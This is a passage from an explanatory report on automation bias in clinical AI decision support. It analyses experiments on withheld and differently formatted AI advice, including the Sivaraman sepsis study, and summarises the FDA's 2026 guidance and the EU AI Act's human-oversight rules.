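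The groups also differed in other ways. The researchers told the withholding group that the AI gave advice when it judged its input to be beneficial, which is a reason to take that advice more seriously. When that group saw no advice, the other participants received a recommendation that could contradict a good answer. Confident people may have accepted less advice because the AI kept contradicting them for no good reason, rather than because it advised them too often.

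Whether withholding advice makes experts safer depends on which cases the AI chooses. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice on 50 of 1,000 cases and experts accept 38% of it, so they follow 19 wrong recommendations. If the AI instead withholds advice on 200 cases, suppose experts accept 53% of the wrong advice that remains. If those 200 cases include 30 of the 50 errors, experts will follow about 11 wrong recommendations. If the AI withholds advice at random, as in this experiment, about 40 errors will remain and experts will follow about 21. Experts must also handle the 200 cases without help, and those may be the hardest ones.

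### One recommendation or several options?

Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment with 228 US critical care physicians, mentioned earlier, mostly contradicted the idea that less directive advice protects an expert's judgment. Many researchers have expected it to, because a doctor who sees several options still has to choose, which resembles cognitive forcing.

The AI compared a patient with sepsis to similar past patients and ranked treatments by how many of those patients had died. On the records of 6,928 patients, its choices appeared better overall than their doctors' choices, but not in several kinds of complex case. The researchers therefore built the experiment around six complex cases, where the AI's advice would often be poor.

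Each physician saw four to six cases, one of them without AI, and the researchers randomly assigned each physician one format of AI advice for the rest. For each case, physicians chose among 14 to 16 plans that combined fluids with vasopressors. Five sepsis experts had rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice, and the highest-rated plans counted as optimal.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
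|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |

Physicians given one recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid (p = 0.002), the only significant difference between any two rows. One recommendation was not significantly better than no AI at all (p = 0.077) or than options to consider (p = 0.14). The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that less directive advice protects judgment, but weaker reason to think a single recommendation improves it.

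Less directive advice could mislead physicians too. When the AI told them to avoid good treatments, the share choosing those treatments fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Some physicians given several options to consider were frustrated that the AI suggested opposing treatments, and 23 of those given options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead. Working out what the advice implied may have distracted physicians from the patient.

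Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation worked better because physicians reconsidered the case and adapted poor advice. Seven participants, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, wrote that the AI had made them think harder. One of the seven said it felt like "someone else was watching over me".

The researchers also compared physicians' choices with the recommended plan. They counted a choice as adjacent if it differed from the recommendation by only one step, such as a smaller amount of fluid.

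| Chose a plan adjacent to the recommendation | No AI | With one recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Cases where the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

Sivaraman and colleagues interpret this as selective, because physicians kept some distance from the advice when it was poor. But physicians who always moved one step towards the advice, without judging its quality, would produce much the same pattern. When the advice was good, almost half of the physicians without AI were one step from the recommended plan, so one step would take them to it. When the advice was poor, more of them were further away, so one step would still leave them one step short.

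Stopping at an adjacent plan happened to work because, in the cases with poor advice, adjacent plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. With only six cases, this may reflect the cases more than the physicians' judgment. Physicians also chose the exact recommendation more often with AI than without it (26.8% against 8.0%), with no significant difference between good and poor advice. A fairer test would include cases in which the best plan was far from the recommendation, so that choosing an adjacent plan would fail.

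The experiment has other limits. It measured expert panel ratings rather than patient survival, and most participants worked at academic hospitals. It also didn't ask physicians to record their own plan first, so a single recommendation might work better or worse with that step added.

### What US and EU rules expect of the reviewer

Since 2016, US law has not treated software that supports clinical decisions as a medical device, and has regulated it more lightly, if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), interprets these criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that one criterion requires the software to be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on them.

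Another criterion excludes software that analyses medical images from the exemption from regulation, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). So a system that reads X-rays or mammograms can't avoid regulation by adding a heatmap. The independent-review criterion matters more for tools that work from text and measurements, such as those that recommend drugs.

This criterion covers only what the software allows professionals to do. It doesn't require them to do it, or require developers to show that professionals catch errors. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues shows how far being able to check can fall short of catching errors, since physicians often accepted wrong answers even when they had the source passages in front of them and had to rate each one.

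On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency now says it generally won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". It could be hard to settle whether only one option qualifies in cases like those in the sepsis experiment, where the experts rated up to four plans as equally good.

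Lawyers writing on JD Supra describe the FDA's current position on automation bias differently. *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the revision removed a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions that had affected whether software counted as merely supporting a professional. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA still warns about automation bias and still regulates software for time-critical decisions as a device. Both could be right if the FDA dropped these points from one criterion and kept them under independent review.

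Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of this bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some police, border and asylum uses.

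These duties do not apply yet, because the 2026 amendment that weakened the AI literacy duty also postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical devices.
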